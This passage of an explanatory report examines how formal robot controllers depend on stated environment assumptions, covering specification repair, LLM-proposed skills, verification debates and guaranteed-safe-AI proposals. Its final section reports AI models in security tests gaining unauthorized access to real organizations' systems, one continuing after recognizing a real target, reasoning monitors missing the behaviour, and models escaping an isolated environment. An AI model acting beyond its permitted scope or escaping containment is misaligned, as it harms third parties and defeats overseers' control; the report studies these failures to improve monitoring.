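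The original assumption now requires only that the door be open at the next step whenever the robot is in the doorway, which is Assumption 1. The robot started with an assumption that was too strong and reached the two assumptions from the first section by weakening it four times and asking one question.

The outcome depends on which variables r includes. Meng and Kress-Gazit note that Wong and colleagues' version used only the inputs. In the doorway specification, the robot's location is an output, so after the first closure, a formula over inputs alone would allow the door to close at any time, including on the robot, and the specification would immediately become unrealizable. Including every variable avoids this but can make the robot synthesize more often. If the specification also had an input for whether the corridor light is on, the formula would record the light before and after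 each step. Each row of the table could then become four separate surprises, and the robot would have to stop and synthesize again for each.

Now suppose the sensor fails and the door closes on the robot. Under the original rules, no new controller can repair this, because the robot is already in a closed doorway, which its safety guarantee forbids. If the robot can reverse out, as in the previous section, it gets back to room A. But the weakened assumption allows the door to close every time the robot tries to cross from A, so the specification is unrealizable again. A person could add the assumption that if the robot keeps trying, the door lets it through infinitely often, or they could have the sensor fixed and restore the old assumption.

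### Patching part of a strategy

Synthesizing the whole controller again can be wasteful if only a small part of the world has changed. Sarid, Xu and Kress-Gazit's *Guaranteeing High-Level Behaviors while Exploring Partially Known Maps* describes a program that did this whenever an exploring robot's sensors found a new region. The program updated the map, rewrote the specification and synthesized a new controller, while preserving the robot's state and its record of completed tasks.

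In *Backtracking temporal logic synthesis for uncertain environments*, Livingston, Murray and Burdick (2012) instead repaired the existing strategy locally. Because part of the problem is set in a space with distances, their algorithm can find the parts of the strategy near an unexpected change, patch them and keep the rest. They proved the algorithm sound and demonstrated it in a grid world. A 2013 paper by Livingston, Prabhakar and colleagues bases the patch on a local version of the kind of fixed-point formula used in synthesis.

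Suppose a robot is crossing a hall of 20 × 20 cells and finds a trolley in its way. Each cell has a rank, as in the section on synthesis, that falls as the robot gets closer to its goal. A program could patch the old strategy by solving a small game on the 5 × 5 block of cells around the trolley. From each cell where the old strategy enters the block, the robot has to reach a cell outside with a lower rank than the cell where it entered. The robot then returns to the old strategy, and because the rank has fallen, it can't loop forever between the patch and the old strategy. The small game has 25 positions instead of 400, so if the work grows with the square of the number of states, solving it takes about 250 times less work.

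A patch like this works only if there is a nearby way around the obstacle. If the trolley blocks the only doorway, the program has to search a larger area, and in the parcel example even full resynthesis would fail without a new assumption.

*Hot-swapping robot task goals in reactive formal synthesis* (2014) applies the same approach to changes in the task. In its experiments, patching a strategy after adding a goal compared favourably with synthesizing a new one from scratch. The old strategy still works after a goal is removed, but a second algorithm cleans up what is left over from that goal. Both algorithms produce annotations that later repairs can use, so a strategy can be patched repeatedly.

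### Adding skills instead of assumptions

Adding Assumption 2 made the specification realizable by restricting the door's behavior. Meng and Kress-Gazit instead give the robot new skills. A skill is an ability such as driving from one region to another or picking up a cup, and it is specified by its preconditions, any intermediate states, and its postconditions. Meng and Kress-Gazit consider it intractable to list every feasible skill in advance, so the user provides only enough for the task under the original assumptions, and the program looks for others when an assumption breaks.

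In Meng and Kress-Gazit's smallest example, a robot has to get from an assembly area to a loading area without being in the same region as an obstacle. Its only skill takes it through an aisle. The user assumes that the obstacle stays in a parallel walkway, but it moves into the aisle. Under Wong and colleagues' method, the user would have to add the assumption that the aisle is free infinitely often, and the robot would wait. Meng and Kress-Gazit's program creates a new skill that takes the robot through the walkway, which the obstacle has just left, so the robot can set off without anyone's help.

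The program searches for skills by making two kinds of random change to the existing ones:

- It takes a step of a skill that ends in a state from which the robot can complete the task, and changes where the step begins to a state from which the robot can't yet do so.
- It takes a step that begins and ends in states from which the robot can't complete the task, and changes where it ends to a state from which the robot can.

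When the specification becomes realizable, the program tries deleting each new skill and keeps only those the robot needs. A motion planner must then turn the remaining skills into movements. If it can't, the program excludes the impossible skill and searches again. This step comes from Pacheck and Kress-Gazit (2023). Earlier, *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks* used suggested skills for tasks that were infeasible from the start, and demonstrated this on a Baxter robot that moved blocks on a table.

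Meng and Kress-Gazit tested their method on a Hello Robot Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm. It had to carry a cup to an assembly table when the cup was full and back to a loading table when it was empty. A motion-capture system tracked the robot and the objects, and the experimenters used a keyboard to signal whether the cup was empty. During one run, they broke three assumptions:

| Violation | New skills | Weakening | Search for skills | Synthesis |
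|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stone appears on the table where the robot was going to put a block. | Put the block where the stone used to be. | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s |
| The cup becomes empty while the robot is carrying it to the assembly table. | Drive back to the loading area, in two stages. | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s |
| A cone blocks the route between the tables. | Drive around the cone in both directions (three skills). | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s |

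The robot finished its task in every case. The search for skills took most of the time, and its results vary because it is random. In another run with the empty cup, the search took 38 seconds but found a single skill that could replace two.

In the parcel example, suppose the building has a longer route from A to B through a yard, which the designer left out because the robot didn't need it. Adding a skill for that route would make the specification realizable again after the door's sensor fails, provided the yard is on the robot's map. But new skills can't compensate for bad hardware or faulty low-level control. Meng and Kress-Gazit acknowledge that if the robot can't reliably locate itself in the walkway, adding a skill that goes through it doesn't help.

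### Language models as a source of repairs

Random search becomes too slow when a specification has many variables. In *INPROVF*, Meng, Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a large language model and kept the formal check on the result. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the robot's surroundings and its current controller from logical notation into ordinary English. This happens once per workspace, before anything goes wrong.
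2. After a violation, the model receives these descriptions, the task and the broken assumption, and proposes new skills in a fixed format.
3. A parser checks the format. The program then weakens the broken assumption, adds the proposed skills to the specification, and uses the synthesis tool slugs to test whether the result is realizable.
4. If the test fails, the program computes a counterstrategy and turns it into a short explanation in English. The model then tries again, up to five times.

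If the counterstrategy leads to a state where the robot has no legal move, the program explains which safety rule a skill has broken, for example by driving the base into the region where the cone stands. If the counterstrategy traps the robot in a cycle, the program lists the goals that the robot can't reach from there.

Meng, Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 12 violations in four workspaces, including a laundry and a hospital emergency room patrolled by a swarm of robots. They ran each violation three times with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024, and 35 of the 36 runs (97%) ended in a repair. The one failure involved a broken folding table in the laundry. The success rate fell to 56% without the English descriptions and to 72% without the explanations of failed attempts.

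In the small factory workspace, with 37 variables, repair with the language model took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 seconds for the older random search. In the three larger workspaces, with 64 to 79 variables, the older method never finished within the 3,000-second limit. When the researchers removed the limit for one violation, the older method ran for more than five hours and then exhausted the computer's memory. They caution that the comparison may be unfair, because the language model ran on highly optimized graphics processors, while the older method ran unoptimized code on an ordinary processor. They also had no standard benchmark, so they created the 12 violations themselves.

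Nonsensical proposals from the language model don't compromise the proof, because slugs rejects any proposal that doesn't make the specification realizable. But the realizability test doesn't check whether the robot can perform each skill. If the model proposes driving through a gap that is too narrow, the skill may pass, so someone still has to check it with a motion planner. A better language model would probably need fewer attempts, but each would still require a realizability test. Meng, Zhou and colleagues list speeding up that test as future work.

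### What repeated weakening can hide

If a program weakens an assumption and keeps the guarantee, the new controller succeeds in every environment where the old one was guaranteed to succeed, and in some others as well. This answers the simplest form of the objection that, after enough surprises, little may be left of the original guarantee without anyone having noticed. Meng and Kress-Gazit's method weakens only assumptions. If it can't find a controller that meets all the guarantees, it stops and tells the user.

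Other methods also weaken guarantees. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, give the example of a bus arbiter that must eventually answer every request and must grant nobody access while the bus is locked. The designer assumes that the bus is never locked. When someone locks it, an earlier repair method by Buckworth and colleagues deletes both the assumption and the rule about locked buses. The new specification is realizable, but an arbiter built from it may grant access to a locked bus. If the method had instead weakened the assumption to "the bus is unlocked infinitely often", the arbiter could have kept all its guarantees by waiting.

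Georgescu and colleagues attribute the mistake to a program that stopped at the first repair it found and couldn't handle assumptions that something happens infinitely often. Their method explores many repairs and ranks them, partly by how much of the original specification they preserve. In their case studies, it found repairs that kept every guarantee.

Keeping every guarantee in the text isn't always enough, though. Another repair they suggest for the same arbiter changes the assumption to "whenever the arbiter grants access, the bus is unlocked". Suppose the bus stays locked forever while a client keeps requesting access. If the arbiter never grants it, the assumption holds but the request goes unanswered, so the arbiter has failed. If the arbiter grants access to the locked bus, it breaks its own rule, but it also makes the assumption false, so the specification counts as satisfied.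 In this situation, the arbiter can satisfy the repaired specification only by making the assumption false, like the robot that parked on the mat. A repaired specification therefore needs the same tests for this problem as a new one, such as those in *Realizability Is Not Enough*.

A guarantee can also become less useful in practice while still holding formally. When the parcel robot assumed that the door was always open, every delivery took two steps. After the repairs, the robot is still guaranteed to keep visiting both rooms, but a delivery may take any length of time. The robot also now relies on Assumption 2, which no monitor can refute, whereas a monitor could check the original assumption at every step.

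Weakening an assumption may also hide a fault that someone ought to fix. Once the weakened assumptions allow the door to close on the robot, the new monitor no longer reports it when this happens. The door's sensor may then stay broken for months, even though people who walk through the door also depend on it. The designer can avoid this by having the robot act on the weakened assumptions but keeping the original monitor running and sending its reports to the building's staff.

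Such reports are useful only if people can understand what changed. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as a main reason to repair specifications explicitly. It tests shields, which are synthesized programs that keep a learning agent from taking unsafe actions, on the video game Seaquest, where a submarine has to watch its depth and oxygen level. When the game violates an assumption, a program weakens the specification and synthesizes a new shield. The changes are small logical formulas that a reviewer can read, unlike changes to a neural network's weights. They only help if someone reads them, though, and a robot that stops for every new combination of irrelevant facts may produce more changes than anyone will read.

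### Repairs that come too late

The repairs on the Stretch robot took between 12 and 98 seconds in total, whereas the door in the earlier example closes in four seconds. If the safety of the robot or someone nearby depends on an assumption that fails, the harm will often happen before the program has found a new skill.

The method also needs a state from which repair is still possible. Meng and Kress-Gazit point out that if the obstacle moves into the aisle while the robot is already there, the robot has broken its safety rule and no new skill can undo this. In their demonstration, the cup became empty before the robot had entered the assembly area, and the cone moved into the robot's path while the robot was still at the loading table. Both times the robot could stop and wait for the repair, which a drone with a failing motor or a car on a motorway may not be able to do safely.

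The program takes the situation just after the violation as its starting point, but the world keeps changing while it searches. If the search takes 95 seconds, a person could move the cone again in that time, and the new controller might have no move for the situation the robot is in when the controller starts.

Faster repair makes these problems less common. A local patch involves fewer states than full synthesis, and a designer can compute repairs for likely violations in advance. But the repair program for shields alternates between a learning program that proposes changes and a synthesis tool that tests them, and this loop can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or violations are frequent.

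It is better to have different parts of the system handle the immediate response and the repair. The recovery transitions in Wong and colleagues' controllers are ready before the robot starts, so the robot can respond at the next step, and the slower repair only has to restore its ability to finish the task. The parcel robot, for example, has a rule that lets it reverse out of the doorway immediately. It can then wait in room A for a minute and a half while a program finds the route through the yard, which only makes the parcel late.

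This arrangement relies on someone having foreseen the need for an immediate response, and repair was supposed to make that foresight unnecessary. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey, describes the same dilemma. Preparing for changes in advance can require too much computation and make the robot perform poorly, but once a change has happened, there may be no response that still provably satisfies the specification. The survey lists synthesis that can handle such changes without losing its guarantees as one of the central open challenges.

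## Whether stated assumptions make guarantees honest and checkable

Writing down assumptions about the environment can show people who rely on a robot what its guarantee depends on without giving them a way to test those conditions, and testing them doesn't necessarily make the robot safer. For example, a building manager can read Assumption 1, that the door stays open for a robot in the doorway, but have no means of testing the door's sensor. Even if a test finds the sensor broken, nobody is safer if the robot keeps driving through.

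Stating assumptions makes a guarantee more honest, at least for readers who understand the notation. Planners that leave fairness implicit, like those in the first section, don't show what their plans depend on. A written list shows which assumptions each guarantee needs. The parcel robot needs only Assumption 1 to stay out of a closed doorway, but it needs both assumptions to make its deliveries. A manager who only worries about the robot getting trapped can ignore Assumption 2.

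In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia and colleagues proposed introspective environment modeling, a design method that looks for assumptions that are sufficient for the guarantee, that the system can check efficiently while it runs, and that people can understand. Ideally these would be the weakest assumptions that work, but Seshia and colleagues accept that a designer may have to settle for stronger ones to meet the other requirements. The deadline that replaced Assumption 2 in the section on monitoring is one such compromise. Seshia and colleagues had extracted monitorable assumptions only in simple cases, and said that the method needed more research to be practical.

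Testing can also show that the stated model is wrong most of the time. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a safety method for a simulated car controlled by a neural network. A monitor was supposed to check whether each change in the car's situation fit the environment model. In early experiments, the simulator and the model diverged so much that this check would have effectively deactivated the method in most situations. The researchers made the method usable again by relaxing the monitor, which now checks only whether the car is in a state that the proof covers. Anyone relying on the proof would need to know that the monitor no longer tests the rest of the model.

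A list of assumptions makes a robot safer only if a person or program responds when one of them fails. In the simulated water tank, for example, the monitor triggered a safe action before the tank overflowed. Most of the evidence in earlier sections likewise comes from simulations and small demonstrations. A list could also make things worse if a manufacturer used it to shift responsibility, by writing "the door's sensor works" and then blaming the building for every accident.

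### Smith's moonrise and Fetzer's argument

The best-known objections are older than most of the methods in this report. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar signals reflected off the rising moon. The people assessing the threat held off responding, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

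A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and the designer writes both in terms of the same model of the world. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency". In one of his examples, a program has to split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the designer forgot to rule out the trivial answer. This kind of mistake is visible on paper, and Smith thought that attempting a proof often reveals it. He considered errors in the model more serious, because formal methods relate programs to models and there was no theory of how models relate to the world. Simulations don't help, since they are also built from models.

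Stated assumptions answer part of this objection. The designers at Thule could have written "every radar echo of this strength comes from a missile" without thinking of the moon, and a reader might then have noticed the exception. A general assumption like this rules out many exceptions that nobody has listed. But Smith also argued that nobody can state everything a specification relies on. A contract for a refrigerator may specify temperature, volume and power consumption, but it won't mention that the refrigerator shouldn't fling projectiles when someone opens the door. People fill such gaps with common sense, which a synthesis program doesn't have.

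Three years later, in *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer made the more sweeping claim that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a running program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures, whereas a running program is a physical process.

Fetzer's article caused an uproar. Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said he had attacked a straw man, because verification researchers didn't promise an absolute guarantee about hardware and had carefully described the limits of their proofs. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had promised something very close to that. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies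 only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive.

In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) refuted in a few lines the claim that no program running on real hardware can be proved to satisfy its specification. If the specification is a logical truth, every program satisfies it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step. This is little comfort to a user, because a specification that every program satisfies requires nothing, and satisfying it is a vacuous success like that of the robot that parked on the mat.

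The logician Jon Barwise took a more useful middle position in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), arguing that all applied mathematics is conditional. A theorem about a bridge or a computer holds if the model fits. There is usually no mathematical proof that it fits, but engineers can still have good evidence that it does. Barwise used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for forgetting the difference between a model and the thing it models. He also thought that computers were easier to model faithfully than their surroundings, and that many bugs were mismatches between the environment the designer had modelled and the one the program ran in.

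A correction to this article shows how an assumption can be lost in quotation. Barwise had quoted Hoare as writing that all the consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to say that the quotation had left out Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that the missing words were ambiguous, since "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

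McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, separated two kinds of specification for a program that directs landings at an airport. One relates the program's outputs to its inputs. For example, it must clear a plane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. A proof can settle whether the program meets this specification. The other requires that the planes land safely, and McCarthy listed what else must be true for that: the sensors detect the planes correctly, the radio works, the pilots obey, the planes function properly and no other aircraft are around.

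Fetzer's argument does not apply to a proof written as "assumptions → guarantee", because the proof is no longer an unconditional claim about a physical machine. Smith's objection still applies, because the list of assumptions may omit one that matters.

### A collision in the doorway

The parcel robot can cause harm even if both of its assumptions are true. Suppose someone walks from room B towards the doorway while the robot is coming from room A:

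| Step | Door | Robot | Person | Violation reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open | A | in B, near the doorway | none |
| 1 | open | doorway | steps into the doorway, and the robot knocks them over | none |
| 2 | open | B | lying in the doorway | none |

The door was open at the step after the robot entered the doorway, so Assumption 1 holds. If the door keeps opening, Assumption 2 holds too. The robot was never in a closed doorway and can go on visiting both rooms, so it also meets its guarantee. The model contains only the door and the robot's location, so neither the synthesis program nor the monitor can represent the person.

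In a building whose doors must close during a fire, the robot could even do harm because Assumption 1 is true. The sensor would hold the door open while the robot crossed, and smoke could get through.

The designer can add an input for whether a person is near the doorway and forbid the robot from entering when someone is. The new specification needs at least two more assumptions, that the detector detects everyone and that nobody steps into the doorway after the robot has entered. These cover people, but not a cable stretched across the floor. A general test for surprising observations might detect the cable when the robot slows down, but it might detect a person only when the robot hits them.

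### Assumptions that are hard to check

Stating Assumption 2 is honest, but no monitor can refute it, so checking it means asking people who know the door. The wording can also mislead. A door that opens once a year satisfies "The door is open infinitely often", and a robot that has waited eleven months for a delivery has not yet violated its guarantee.

Sensors cause a different problem, because the controller and the monitor often depend on the same ones. Suppose the door sensor gets stuck at "open". The robot drives into a closed door, and the monitor for Assumption 1 reports no violation because its input never showed the door closing. In the floor-plan method of Kress-Gazit and colleagues, the formula doesn't include the assumption that sensors are perfect, so a monitor built from the formula wouldn't check that assumption.

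A second sensor helps if it fails independently. If each sensor gives a wrong reading once in 1,000 crossings, both are wrong about once in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, such as a faulty power supply, both are wrong about once in 10,000 crossings, a hundred times as often. A designer who adds a sensor should therefore state independence as another assumption.

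A long list of assumptions is a problem even if each one is clear and a monitor can check it. Suppose a specification has 40 assumptions, each of which holds on 99% of days, independently of the others. A reviewer checking them one by one will probably accept them all. But all 40 hold together on only about 67% of days, so on about one day in three some part of the proof doesn't apply. Programs that weaken an assumption after every surprise also lengthen the text each time, making the gradual weakening harder to notice.

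People do read short specifications. For example, ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in the one for the bus arbiter described in the earlier section on synthesis. For longer specifications, it would probably help to record beside each assumption which guarantee depends on it, who can vouch for it and what the robot does if it fails. A reader could then start with the few assumptions that people's safety depends on and check those that affect only delivery times later.

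### Guaranteed safe AI

The same dispute has returned over a more ambitious proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification in the world model or bounds the probability that it fails to. The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

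This guarantee also holds if the environment behaves as described, but the environment may now include the economy or the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the obvious objection that nobody can model such things accurately enough.

They first say that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably stays safe in the model for n steps, then it stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, that bound is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The formula shows how the guarantee weakens over time, but someone has to supply ε, just as someone had to supply the largest unexpected inflow for the water tank. Events nobody has thought of are the hardest to include in that estimate.

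Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that reliably carried out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. I find this less convincing, because a model inside a neural network may be accurate without people being able to inspect it. They suspect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when a model has to describe people. They suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. Reactive synthesis treats the door the same way, with the same drawback. If the set is too large, no useful system can meet the requirement, as happened when the designer deleted Assumption 1.

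Dalrymple and colleagues' last reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". In testing, for example, a million miles of safe driving is evidence about the next million only if conditions stay similar, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. When assumptions are explicit, a regulator can challenge a particular one. This is a good argument for disclosure, but disclosing an assumption doesn't make it true. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the system to watch for signs that the world model is wrong, and to have a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state, since a self-driving car, for instance, can't simply turn off its controller on the road.

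Later work has mostly confirmed that the world model is the hard part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but notes that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, warns that a model's predictive accuracy isn't enough to establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions and can persist when the system updates itself.

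Other critics argue that proof has limits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents a proof that any sound verification system whose results a computer could list has a limit that more computing power can't remove. The limit comes from a mismatch between how much the system can describe and how much information a particular case contains. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about approving AI agents. Developers may be able to work within these limits, because the results still allow proofs for some programs, and a developer can choose to build one that is easy to verify. The parcel robot's controller is one such program, and its weakness was not in the proof.

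Verification is probably most useful at present for narrower guarantees. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers guarantees about what an AI agent can do to the outside world, whatever the agent's aims. Its central assumption is that every external effect the agent can cause passes through one verified boundary. It recommends sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and other safeguards to help make this true. It also lists what the proof leaves out, including timing, hardware behaviour and whether the agent tells the truth.

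*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and predicts that AI coding agents will make it cheaper and more widely usable. If so, more systems will come with proofs, and checking the proofs' assumptions will be a larger share of the remaining work.

### The isolation assumption in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic discovered that it had wrongly assumed its models were isolated from the internet during security tests. Before release, it tests its Claude models on simulated break-ins, with some of the usual safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open without either company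 knowing. The models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in test records that its first search had missed.

None of these tests came with a formal proof, but the reasoning behind them was conditional in the same way. Removing the safeguards was acceptable if the environment was sealed. The prompt stated this assumption, but that didn't lead anyone to check it. After the harm had happened, the statement did give investigators something definite to look for when they searched the records for runs that had reached the internet.

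The sentence may also have made the models' behaviour worse. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how one of them, Claude Mythos 5, had interpreted the evidence it saw. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the preceding context, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real about 1% of the time. It described 72% of the evidence as part of the simulation and otherwise did not address whether the evidence was real.

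The researchers then edited the evidence and re-ran the model from just before it committed to a harmful plan. With stronger signs that the target was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet made the model abandon its original route every time, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

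Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but continued. It took the company to be part of the task because the name matched the fictional target's and the company was reachable from the exercise. The prompts hadn't specified which systems were in scope, and the model relied on a second, unstated assumption that anything it could reach was a permitted target.

The isolation assumption would have been fairly easy to check, because "no connection to the internet exists" is a safety assumption, which a single successful connection refutes. Anthropic acknowledged that validating every access path before the tests and monitoring them live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic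 now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity while it runs.

The monitor needs evidence that doesn't come from the model. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the models' reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The gripper monitor in an earlier section had a similar fault when its model included the assumption it was supposed to check. A record of network connections doesn't depend on what the AI model writes about them. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably in tests.

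Anthropic also recommends replacing claims about the environment with instructions, such as changing "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet". This moves the condition from the assumptions to the guarantees, so the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. A synthesized controller would follow such a rule at every step, but a language model may not. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

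Checking the assumption before the test isn't enough either, because it can become false later. Shortly before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI reported that several of its models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Someone inspecting that environment beforehand could easily have found it properly sealed, so only monitoring during the run could have caught the escape.
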